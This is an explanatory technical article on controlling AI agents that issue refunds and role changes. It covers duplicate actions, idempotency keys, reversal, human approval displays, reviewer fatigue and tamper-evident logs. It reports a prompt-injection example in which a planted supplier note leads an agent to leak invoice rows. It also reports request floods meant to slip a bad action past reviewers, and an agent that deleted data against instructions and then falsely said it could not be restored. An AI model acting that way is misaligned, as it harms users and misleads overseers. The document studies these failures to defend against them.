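Each task ran only once per condition, and the services were synthetic. Fable's provider refused 107 of its 288 requests to carry out a task, so Fable's figures come from a selected group of runs. The late check let no unauthorized change through, but this was inevitable because the service and the grader applied the same rule. A late check won't cover a relevant fact that the company forgot to include.

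### One approval, two refunds

An approved change can also happen twice. Suppose the executor sends the $310 refund and the billing system pays it, but the connection breaks before the reply arrives. The executor can't distinguish this from a refund that was never paid, so the agent proposes it again. If the gate records only which tokens it has seen, it treats the proposal as a new request and issues a new token. The billing system then pays the refund again, even though no token was reused.

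Here, the billing system would probably reject the second refund because $620 is more than the $400 the customer paid. A repeated $150 refund or $90 credit would not exceed that limit.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this semantic replay in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* and measured how often agents ask for the same thing again. They gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome and ran each combination three times, for 10,152 runs. The agents made an equivalent request in 39.8% of runs. The share was 58.0% after a lost reply, 46.0% after a timeout, 31.0% after an ambiguous result and 24.0% after a handover to another agent or a restart.

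These figures count repeated requests, not duplicate payments. But with ordinary single-use tokens, the system issued a new token for every repeated request, even though it always rejected the old one. Suppose a company makes 1,000 refunds a month, averaging $100 each, and loses the reply to 1% of them. If agents asked again 58% of the time and every new token led to a payment, the company would lose about $580 a month. Reviewers would rarely see these refunds because most would be below the review threshold.

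### Issued, prepared, committed

Xu and colleagues propose CapLease, which keeps a lasting record of each approval and of how many times the agent may use it. For a single refund, the record goes through three states.

1. **Issued.** The gate records the approval, the exact change and the number of permitted uses. If the agent makes an equivalent request under the same approval, it receives the existing record and no additional permission.
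2. **Prepared.** Just before sending the refund, the executor moves the record from issued to prepared. The database lets only one request do this, so a simultaneous second request fails. The executor also computes an idempotency key from the record's identifier, and the billing system can use this key to recognise a retry.
3. **Committed.** The billing system returns a receipt with the same key, and the executor marks the record as committed.

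If the executor crashes after sending the refund, it finds the record in the prepared state when it restarts. It then sends the same refund with the same key, and the billing system returns the earlier result without paying again. An approver can withdraw the approval only while the record is in the issued state, because after that the refund may already have been sent.

The researchers stopped and restarted the software in 12,000 tests, at twelve different points in the process. Duplicates occurred only when the receiving system didn't respect the key, because the record can limit how often the executor accepts a request but can't control what another company does with it. An ordinary server database with the same records worked as well as CapLease's signed tokens, so a company doesn't need a new token format for this protection.

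The gate has to decide when two requests belong to the same approval. This is easy for the administrator role because Martin signed once. But rule R-2 allows the $310 refund without a reviewer, so there is no signature to count. If the gate treated every new proposal as a new decision, an agent could get the same invoice refunded twice by starting a second plan. A simple safeguard is to refuse further refund proposals for an invoice while the outcome of an earlier one is unknown. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has a similar rule. Once a change may have happened, the caller must look up the original key or ticket to find out whether it did, and may not submit an equivalent new action.

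The key also has to come from the right data. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent, the action, its details and a block of time. This needs no stored record, but a retry gets a new key if it happens in the next block or comes from another agent. Two legitimate $90 credits in the same block would get the same key, and the customer would receive only one. A key based on a stored approval avoids these problems.

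### When checking the account is not enough

A careful agent could check whether the refund has arrived before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works with nine models in 25,930 simulated runs. When the change had happened and only the reply was missing, the leading models made a duplicate in 0.5% of cases. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 58.0% that Xu and colleagues found, because they counted requests, while Li counted completed duplicates. Li's agents were also instructed to do everything exactly once, and duplicates became more common without that instruction.

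The leading models did much worse when the original request was still on its way. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and both requests went through. This produced a duplicate in 56% of cases. When the network itself delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of cases, because the agent saw no error and had no reason to check.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this without a known limit on how long a request may take. An agent that sees no refund can't tell whether the request is lost or delayed, so it will leave some customers unpaid if it never retries and refund some twice if it does. Waiting helps only when delays are short. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking led to the correct result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84%.

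Idempotency keys worked better. When Li made them available for every change, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 delayed requests that agents repeated with the original key led to a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had made up a new key for the retry. The executor, not the agent, should therefore create the key.

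Some common remedies made things worse. Automatically repeating failed requests lowered the share of fully correct runs from 72% to 50%. A tool described as checking before any retry also made one model less likely to ask a person for help. Agents usually asked a person when they couldn't check a change at all, and they caused fewer duplicates in those cases than when they could check an incomplete record.

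An agent's final report is a poor way to find duplicates. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. The vendor should compare its own records with the payment provider's list of refunds every day. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) describes a test in which an independent record revealed all eight changes that had bypassed the controlled path. The system could not have found any of them in its own records.

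### How long a key lasts

Keys protect against duplicates only while the receiving system stores them. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the company may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, after which it treats a request with the same key as new. If a request reuses a stored key with different details, Stripe returns an error. *Idempotent requests* from Chargebee, a billing software company, gives a window of only 30 minutes.

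These periods start when the executor first sends the request, so a slow approval beforehand does no harm, but a late retry can. Suppose the refund gets no reply at 17:05, and the executor passes the case to an employee who presses "retry" at 17:50. The old key would still prevent a duplicate at Stripe, but no longer at Chargebee. The executor should store the time of the first attempt and disable the retry button before the key expires.

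### When step 2 gets no reply

The customer's change to the $90 plan is done, and the executor has sent the $310 refund but received no reply. Its next step should depend on what it can find out about the refund.

| What the executor knows | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The billing system refused the refund before any money moved | Stop the plan and tell the agent why |
| There is no reply, and the key is still valid | Send the same refund again with the same key |
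| The key has expired, and the billing system lists the refund under that key | Mark step 2 as done and go on to step 3 |
| The key has expired, and the billing system lists no refund | Keep the amount reserved and hand the case to staff |

In the last case, the missing entry doesn't prove that the refund failed. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a list can be out of date and that an expired key never justifies a retry. An employee should ask the payment provider whether the original request can still go through. Until the provider answers, the agent should tell the customer that the refund is awaiting confirmation, since "failed" might be wrong and would encourage her to ask again.

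The administrator role doesn't depend on the refund, but the token includes an instruction to stop if a step fails. If the provider takes two days to answer, the customer has to wait for her role because of a payment problem. The vendor can avoid this by writing the plan so that step 3 requires only Martin's approval and the facts about the two users. Otherwise, the gate should create a new plan that contains only the role and reuse Martin's approval if it is still valid.

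*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that a correct refusal is still a failure if it leaves the user stuck halfway. The warning applies when the billing system rejects the refund because the customer's card is closed. She now pays the right price but is still missing $310. The executor should stop, but the case then has to go to the staff who handle refunds that can't return to the original card.

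Ordinary software can help the agent choose what to do next. Zhu and colleagues gave two models the same interrupted tasks, with either the available evidence alone or the evidence plus a planning program's recommendation. The recommendation raised the number of tasks with a confirmed, safe result from 9 to 30 out of 58. A separate check prevented unsafe actions in both versions. The tasks were simulated and the planner knew every possible outcome in advance, so it would probably do less well with a real payment provider.

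### Expired approvals and unavailable services

If the approval service is unavailable, the gate can't find out whether Martin has withdrawn his approval. Das's draft forbids treating this uncertainty as permission, and a timeout doesn't count as a yes either. But the gate doesn't always have to refuse the change outright. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) distinguishes several situations:

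- If the approver has withdrawn the approval, the gate refuses the change.
- If a required fact is missing but may become available, the gate holds the change until a deadline and has a rule for what happens then.
- If the existing approval is insufficient but someone could give a new one, the gate requests it and checks everything again afterward.

For the customer's role, the gate could retry the approval service every few minutes until the token expires at six. After that, Martin would have to approve again, unless his own approval lasts longer than the token. An outage should never extend an approval automatically, because the facts are especially likely to have changed after a long delay.

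Expiry is less clear when an approval runs out after the request is sent but before it is processed. Suppose the executor sends the refund at 17:59 and the billing system processes it at 18:01. Zhu and colleagues distinguish systems that check authority when they accept a request from those that check it when they make the change. The first kind would pay the refund and the second would refuse it. Either rule can work for a refund, but the vendor should know which one its provider uses. Checking when the change is made is safer for an administrator role.

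If the first request never arrived, a retry after six o'clock would make the refund for the first time, under an expired token. The executor should therefore look for the original refund first. If it can't find one, it should treat the case as unresolved and send it to staff.

### Reversing a completed step

Some plans make sense only if every step succeeds. If an agent gives a customer a $310 credit in return for a one-year commitment and the billing system then rejects the commitment, the vendor will want to reverse the credit. Programmers call such a reversal "compensation". In a traditional design called a saga, each step is paired with an action that reverses it. If a later step fails, the software reverses the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

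If the customer's refund failed, a strict saga would wrongly undo her plan change and return her to the $400 plan, which she never wanted. The vendor therefore has to decide, for each set of actions the agent proposes, whether the steps depend on each other, and the approver should see that decision.

*AtomicFaaS* (2026) lists three ways compensation differs from truly undoing a change. Other people and systems can see the change until someone reverses it, some effects are permanent, and the restored state is only roughly equivalent to the original.

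| Change | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Plan change | Return to the old plan | Data or features lost in the meantime |
| Credit | Withdraw the unspent part | Anything the customer has already bought with it |
| Refund | Charge the customer again | The whole loss, if she refuses or the card is declined |
| Administrator role | Remove the role | Exported data and newly invited users |
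| Hold on an account | Lift the hold | Sales lost while it was in place |

The sources differ on whether a reversal needs its own authorisation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes it in the original permission, while *Agent libOS* (2026) treats it as a new action that must be authorised separately. Relying on the original permission is reasonable for lifting a hold or withdrawing an unspent credit a few minutes later. Charging a customer's card is a new sensitive change, and the customer should agree to it. Removing an administrator also needs a new check, because that person may have become the only administrator in the meantime.

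The vendor should decide in advance which action reverses which change. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system for letting a language model choose the reversing action and its details, since the model can get either one wrong. A reversal request can also get no reply, so it needs its own record and idempotency key. The vendor must also wait to send it until the outcome of the original change is certain. If the vendor charges a customer $310 to reverse a refund that never arrived, she will have lost the $310 twice.

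Few agent systems provide for any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, classified 435 works and found that only 27 included a way to reverse changes. A company buying an agent system should therefore test what happens when a refund goes through but the reply is lost, and when a later step fails.

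## Helping reviewers catch bad requests

A late check and an idempotency key don't help if the reviewer approved a change that she should have refused.

### Four things to judge

To judge a request, a reviewer needs to know what the customer asked for, what will change, what happened before, and whether the company can undo the change. A $400 refund may look fine until she learns that the customer asked for $40 or received a credit for the same complaint last week. She needs stronger evidence for changes that are harder to undo, so she needs more to approve a new administrator than a plan change.

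Many approval requests omit most of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of programming agents that damaged or leaked users' files, or could have done so. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't reveal the real effect (some reports had both problems). For example, a user who approved a short command to run a setup script also approved whatever the script contained. A request to add Dana to Quarter-End Helpers has the same flaw if it gives only the group's name. People mostly report striking failures, so these reports can't show how common such requests are.

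### Martin's request, badly and well written

The customer's request for the administrator role goes to Martin, the other administrator at her company. Here is a poor version of what he might receive.

```
The support assistant needs your approval

To finish a billing correction for your account, I need to update the access settings for a colleague who is taking over from someone who left.

[ Approve ]     [ Not now ]
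```

Every sentence may be true, but Martin can't tell who would gain access or what she could do with it. The role sounds like a detail of a billing matter. He also can't refuse, because "Not now" only postpones the question.

In the better version, the gate writes the request from its own records. Suppose somebody reset the customer's password the night before.

```
Make user 118 an administrator of account 4417?

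ASKED        By user 118 in the support chat, 12 March, 10:42:
             "Please give me the administrator role. My colleague
             had it, and he has left."
             We have not checked this statement.

WILL CHANGE  She could also
             - add and remove users, including you
             - replace the payment card
             - export all customer data

BEFORE       11 March, 23:10   password reset for user 118
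             12 March, 10:42   same message asks for the $90 plan
                               and a refund of $310
             No earlier request for this role

UNDO         You can remove the role if you are still an administrator.
             Nobody can take back data she has exported.

IN SHORT     A user whose password changed last night could export
             all customer data and remove you.

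[ Approve ]  [ Refuse ]  [ Refuse and block further requests ]
If you do not answer by 18:00, nothing changes.
```

The request shows the password reset next to the permissions she would gain, without implying that she did anything wrong. Martin may know that she forgot her password, or he may decide to call her.

The two refusal buttons follow a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 about their agents' permission requests. The paper recommends letting people reject either one action or the whole approach, and making it clearer whether an action can be reversed.

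### Four displays and 960 decisions

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fuller requests lead to better decisions. The study recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. After two practice rounds, each volunteer decided on 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents or purchasing. Six of the requests broke a restriction the agent's user had set at the start.

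The plainest display contained a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a complete log in time order. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them differently. It quoted the user's restriction word for word, took the exact action from the system's records, stated the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, and linked each claim to the events behind it. The ledger never labelled a request as a violation, so the volunteers had to judge that themselves.

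| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points when people saw the log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points with the ledger. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 points. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may be no better than the log at preventing them. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than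 with the log, though the interval for that difference only just excludes zero. They found both the log and the ledger much more demanding than the short description.

Half of the requests in the experiment were malicious, which gave the volunteers a reason to stay alert. A refund queue usually has far fewer bad requests. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 requests and 2% are bad. At the rates in the table, replacing the short description with the ledger would stop about six more bad requests, but reviewers would also turn down about 57 more good ones. If each good request turned down costs $100 and the extra reading time costs $190 in total, the ledger would pay off only if the average bad request cost more than about $960.

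Reviewers who expect most requests to be honest would probably refuse fewer honest ones, so the real figure may be lower. They might also catch fewer bad requests. Until a company has measured both rates, the fuller display is easiest to justify for large sums and for requests like Martin's.

### When every step looks harmless

Some bad requests look harmless even when the reviewer sees all their details. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only if she knows how the agent made the file.

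Suppose a customer receives a $90 goodwill credit on Monday, someone adds a new bank account on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the agent proposes to pay out the customer's $90 balance. Each step may be within the rules. In Wednesday's request, the agent should state that the payout would turn a goodwill credit into cash and send it to a bank account added the day before.

In the experiment, volunteers approved 22 of 80 such multi-step violations with the ledger and 29 of 80 with the log. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each display. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and Hossain and colleagues suggest showing how each step led to the next.

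The summary also has to be correct, as it was in the test with volunteers. In a separate test without people, the program that would supply the facts for such summaries flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that evidence was missing for the other six. It recognised 86% of the multi-step violations. This fell to 60% without its record of which file came from which, and to 64% when some events were missing from its log.

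A wrong summary is dangerous because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated aid suggests without checking it. The paper proposes testing whether reviewers notice deliberately wrong summaries, but its experiment didn't include any. In the meantime, when the gate can't find a piece of information, such as who added the bank account, it should report that to the reviewer instead of leaving the line empty.

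### What people do with many requests

The volunteers made only 12 decisions each. Programmers who use agents can face dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day, and most of the evidence on volume comes from them.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask users for approval before it runs commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, because if 2% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer still approves 98%, close to the 100% approved by someone who never reads them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests more critically than others.

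To find out whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a programming study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which the software never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

This is the closest available evidence on rare bad requests, but refund reviewers may do better. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and they had no code of their own at risk. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different testers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

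*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier and later reviews by the same 400 people, who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents and completed 11,429 reviews. The share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments on the code fell by 22%. Over roughly the same months, approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell.

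That pattern suggests habituation, in which people pay less attention to something they see repeatedly. But the agents' code may also have improved, and the study didn't measure its quality directly. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so growing backlogs may have contributed.

People also admit to taking shortcuts. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than others, so warning reviewers about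 the danger may not be enough. However, the difference may be because heavy users hear about more problems.

Other users turn off approval requests altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The vendor's refund reviewers shouldn't have a "don't ask again" button, because a tired reviewer who clicked it would be changing the approval rules.

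### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers tire, sending them more requests can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation. Turan labelled 125 possible actions of a programming agent by hand, 42 as safe and 83 as dangerous enough to need approval or a block. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen score ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer whose reliability fell with the number of earlier reviews, *n*:

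reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

*C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If *C* is 25, she makes no mistakes at first, but catches 60% of dangerous actions after 45 reviews and only 20% from 65 reviews onward. Turan then varied the score at which actions went to review.

| Reviews before tiring (*C*) | Share of actions to review for the best result | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through if all went to review |
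|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, reviewing everything was never the best policy, but he acknowledges that this result follows from the fatigue he assumed, which he did not measure in real people. The simulated reviewer is perfect when fresh and never takes a break. Two thirds of the simulated actions are dangerous, while almost all real refund requests are fine. The simulation is a good reason to measure how reviewers perform late in the day, but a company shouldn't adopt 64% or 72% as a target.

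### A month in the review queue

A simple calculation can show whether reviewers have enough time. Suppose the vendor's agents send 1,500 requests a month to one reviewer, who has 120 hours for them. At six minutes each she can handle 1,200, so 300 are left over.

After two months, 600 requests are waiting, enough to fill ten working days. If requests expire after 14 days, as they do at Stripe, they now begin to expire before the reviewer reaches them. From then on, about 300 a month expire unread. If 2% of requests are wrong, about 294 of those 300 would have been legitimate.

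She could also clear the queue by spending only 4.8 minutes on each request. Of the 1,500 requests, 30 are wrong. If she reviews 1,200 properly and catches 60% of the errors in them, she stops about 14. Hurrying through all 1,500 would be better only if she still caught more than 48% of the errors. If the vendor exempts the 300 smallest requests, the errors she misses will also cost less. Raising the review threshold openly is therefore usually better than letting her hurry.

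A queue can be slow even when the reviewer has enough time on average, because requests arrive irregularly. Let *u* be the share of her available time that reviews take up. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula gives

average wait = review time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

| Requests a month | Share of her time | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 960 | 80% | 24 minutes |
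| 1,080 | 90% | 54 minutes |
| 1,140 | 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| 1,188 | 99% | 9 hours 54 minutes |

The wait counts only her reviewing hours, so at 99% it is more than one and a half working days. The 48 extra requests between the last two rows add eight hours to everyone's wait. A manager who plans to fill all of the reviewer's time will therefore create a queue that tempts her to hurry.

### Shortening the queue

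The vendor can hire another reviewer, but several cheaper remedies are worth trying first.

| Remedy | Effect on the 1,500 requests | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicates | 1,300 remain if 200 repeat a waiting request | Two separate $90 credits may look like one |
| Raise the review threshold | 1,050 remain if 250 more are now too small | Only the random sample covers those 250 |
| Limit waiting requests per agent and customer | None in an ordinary month, but it stops a sudden flood | Honest requests wait longer if many customers share a limit |
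| Rotate reviewers | None, but nobody reviews for too long | More people need training |
| Refuse on timeout | Old requests leave the queue | Honest customers lose their refunds |

Merging duplicates and raising the threshold would reduce the reviewer's load to 87.5% and the average wait to 42 minutes. Merging should come first because it doesn't reduce control. The merged request should show how often someone has asked, since five attempts in one day are useful evidence.

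Sending reviewers fewer requests saves time but doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed all 18 actions approved 40% of these seven. When a model handled the routine actions and passed on only ten, including all seven that overreached, participants still approved 46% of the seven.

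A third group wrote standing rules in advance. They mostly chose "ask" and then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Yan cautions that this rate isn't directly comparable with the others because the participants' own rules determined which actions they saw. An 18-action day is also too short to show much relief from fatigue. Still, a company can't assume that a shorter queue will raise its catch rate.

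Some changes can wait and be reviewed together at the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen the result. On 112 routine tasks, it reduced interruptions without lowering the success rate. The vendor could do the same with plan changes by scheduling them for the evening and showing the reviewer the day's list. Refunds can also wait, but the reviewer must be able to reject each one separately.

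Limits on requests matter most when someone deliberately floods a reviewer with requests to hide a bad one. Kodathala and colleagues were able to check seven agent frameworks for such limits, and none capped the number of requests within a run. Their own design caps the requests waiting per session and per user, merges duplicates and locks out a requester after repeated refusals. Floods still succeeded against a simulated human approver in 45% to 60% of attempts, so the system also needs to alert another employee.

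Anthropic says Claude Code's automatic mode stops and escalates to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A support agent serves many customers at once, so a similar lockout after three refusals for one customer should block further requests only for that customer.

Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and taking a second look at those who have approved many requests in a row, but they didn't test either remedy. A long run of approvals is normal when 98% of requests are good, so it should lead to checking the requests rather than accusing the reviewer.

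If a timeout counted as approval, anyone who could fill the queue could get a request through. Refusing requests that time out protects the vendor when the queue overflows, but it also turns down honest customers. The vendor should therefore tell the customer that nobody has reviewed her request, renew it once with priority, and count every timeout as a failure of its own staffing.

### Testing with planted requests

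The vendor can measure how often reviewers miss bad requests by planting some and counting how many the reviewers approve. It can't get this rate from the approval log alone, because a missed error looks the same there as a correct approval. If the vendor plants 60 bad requests over several months and reviewers approve 15, the miss rate is 15 / 60, or 25%.

With only 60 tests, the measured miss rate could be off by chance. Its 95% interval, calculated with the standard Wilson method, runs from 16% to 37%, so the catch rate lies between 63% and 84%. That would put the smallest refund worth reviewing between about $240 and $320, a range precise enough for setting a threshold.

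Twenty tests per reviewer are too few to rank individuals. If a reviewer approved five of 20 bad test requests, the 95% confidence interval for her approval rate would run from 11% to 47%. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many tests.

The planted requests have to resemble real errors, such as a refund after the deadline, a second refund for the same complaint or a role that conflicts with one the person already has. Each should clearly break a written rule, because reviewers can reasonably disagree about borderline cases. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, their agreement was only 0.52, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement by chance. Some tests should also omit a relevant fact from the summary but keep it in the linked records, to check for automation bias.

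If the vendor put all 60 tests into one month with 1,500 real requests, the share of bad requests would rise from 2% to almost 6%. Reviewers would have more reason to look closely, and the measured catch rate would probably be too high. Ten tests a month would raise the share much less. The vendor should spread them over the whole day so that it can compare catch rates in the first and last hours.

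A test that plants errors for reviewers to catch should also include unusual but legitimate requests, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted error. The vendor can then learn how often a reviewer refuses good requests, and it doesn't lose a customer when the reviewer refuses a test request.

The executor must never carry out a planted request. The safest arrangement is to use test-only accounts and have the executor reject any change to them. The gate needs a list of the tests, kept secret from everyone who reviews requests. Reviewers should know that tests occur and learn the answer soon after each one, because expecting feedback kept people careful in the experiments on pairs.

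### Whether review mainly shifts the blame

A company that has a person review its agent's requests also has someone to blame when one goes wrong. The company chooses the agent, writes the requests and decides how many arrive each day, but the log records the reviewer's name when a bad refund goes through. If she had six minutes and a vague description, and had already seen hundreds of requests that were fine, her approval adds little protection and mainly makes the company's error look like her own.

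This fairly describes some review systems, and the planted tests can show which ones. Reviewing 1,500 requests at $4 each costs $6,000 a month. At a 75% catch rate, reviewers stop 22 or 23 of the 30 bad requests, at about $267 each. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, they stop about four, at about $1,470 each. For small refunds, most of the money would then buy sign-offs rather than prevent losses.

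Even a reviewer with a good catch rate will miss some bad requests, and who is responsible depends on why she missed them. She can fairly be held responsible for ignoring a warning on her screen if she had time to read it and the authority to refuse the request. The company is responsible if the request left out a relevant fact, or if the company sent her 90 requests that day instead of 60. It can put this division into practice by giving her the right to stop taking requests when the queue is too long, without penalizing her for the delay.

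If reviewers still catch too few bad requests after the company has improved the requests and shortened the queue, it should stop relying on review for those changes. It can lower the amount agents may refund, or let them only collect the facts for an employee who then makes the refund.

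## Keeping evidence that can be checked

Months after the change, someone at the customer's company may ask who made user 118 an administrator and who approved it. By then Martin may have left, the vendor may have rewritten its rules, and the agent won't have retained the conversation. The answer has to come from a record, and the person asking needs to be able to check whether anyone has altered it.

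### The record of one change

Here is the record of the role change, which was step 3 of the customer's plan. (The digests are invented.)

```
CHANGE 7f3a-3    Account 4417

REQUEST     12 March, 10:42, support chat, user 118:
            "Please give me the administrator role. My colleague
            had it, and he has left."
PROPOSED    10:43, agent support-2, configuration 19
            Grant the administrator role to user 118    84d1...
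RULE        Policy version 58, rule A-1: another administrator
            must approve
            Facts used: Martin is an administrator;
            password reset for user 118 on 11 March
DISPLAY     Page shown to Martin, full text stored      3b6f...
APPROVAL    12:04, Martin, passkey 2
            Valid signature over 84d1...
RESULT      12:06, identity system confirms the role, event 55102
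REVERSAL    3 June, 09:20, Martin removed the role, change 9c02-1

AGENT'S EXPLANATION (not evidence of the reason)
            "The user needs this role to manage billing."
```

The rule needs a version number because limits change. If the vendor lowers its review threshold from $333 to $250 in May, an auditor who applies the new limit to the $310 refund from March will report a violation that never happened. The record also needs the facts the gate used, since Martin may no longer be an administrator when the auditor checks the record.

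The vendor should store the full text of the page displayed to Martin. A digest can only confirm a text that somebody still has, so without the full text nobody could show whether the page told him about the password reset. The refund needed no approver, so its record should name rule R-2 in the approver field, because an empty field could also mean that someone skipped the approval.

Approval and execution need separate entries because an approved change can still fail. Stripe sends one event when a reviewer approves a request and another when the action succeeds or fails. Its security history covers the request and the reviewer's decision, but the documentation doesn't say that it includes the outcome, so a company should save the success or failure events itself. For a role change, an auditor can use the event number from the identity system to look up the change in a system that the gate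 doesn't control.

The record above combines several entries. In a log that nobody may edit, the vendor can't add the reversal to the March entry, so Martin's removal of the role in June gets a new entry that refers to the March one.

### What the agent's explanation is worth

The record keeps the agent's explanation separate because the explanation isn't evidence of why the agent acted. A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, and it may not match what led to the tool call. If a planted instruction caused a request for a role change, the agent may still write that the user needs the role for billing.

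*Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes a July 2025 case on the programming platform Replit. An agent erased live records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then claimed that the data couldn't be restored, but it could. According to the slides, the agent's own account was the only record. The slides recommend recording the expected effects before a change and the observed effects afterward, so that a company can compare the agent's account with what happened.

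The agent's explanation is still worth keeping because it records what the agent told the customer or the approver. In a dispute like Jake Moffatt's with Air Canada, those words may matter more than the reason behind them.

To investigate a cause, the vendor needs the material the agent received. *Response to Consultation*, which Erik P submitted to the Financial Stability Board as a private individual, proposes a signed receipt for every action. Each receipt would contain digests of the inputs that influenced the action and of the values in the tool call, but not the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text that some models write before answering. Blocked requests would also get receipts, with a code for the reason. If an attachment turns out to contain a planted instruction, the vendor can search for its digest to find every other conversation that included the same file. The search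 finds only exact copies, and the vendor can read the instruction only if it has also stored the file.

### Three linked entries

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) observe that a laboratory notebook's numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert or remove an entry without leaving marks, whereas someone can change a digital file without leaving any. They propose including information from earlier entries in each new one.

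A hash chain applies this to a log. The gate computes the digest of each entry from the entry's content and the digest of the entry before it. Real logs use functions whose results are too long to work out by hand, so in this example the digest is just the last three digits of

7 × previous digest + number in the entry

The chain starts from zero and contains the customer's three changes.

| Entry | Calculation | Stored digest |
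|---|---|---|
| 1. Move to the $90 plan | 7 × 0 + 90 = 90 | 090 |
| 2. Refund of $310 | 7 × 90 + 310 = 940 | 940 |
| 3. Administrator role for user 118 | 7 × 940 + 118 = 6,698 | 698 |

Suppose an employee steals $90 and tries to hide it by changing the refund in entry 2 to $400. Anyone who recalculates that entry gets 7 × 90 + 400 = 1,030, so the digest should be 030, but the recorded digest is 940. If he replaces 940 with 030, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the calculation gives 7 × 30 + 118 = 328 but the recorded digest is 698.

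With the toy function, it is easy to find two entries that share a digest. For example, a refund of $1,310 gives 1,940 and has the same digest as the real one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two such entries with a sound digest function.

### When the owner rewrites the log

An employee who can edit the whole log can also replace 698 with 328, and then every calculation works again. He could also delete entry 3, since the first two entries form a valid chain without it. The chain alone can't reveal either change, because the employee controls everything the auditor checks. Haber and Stornetta recognised a similar weakness in their scheme, where the one remaining fraud was a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

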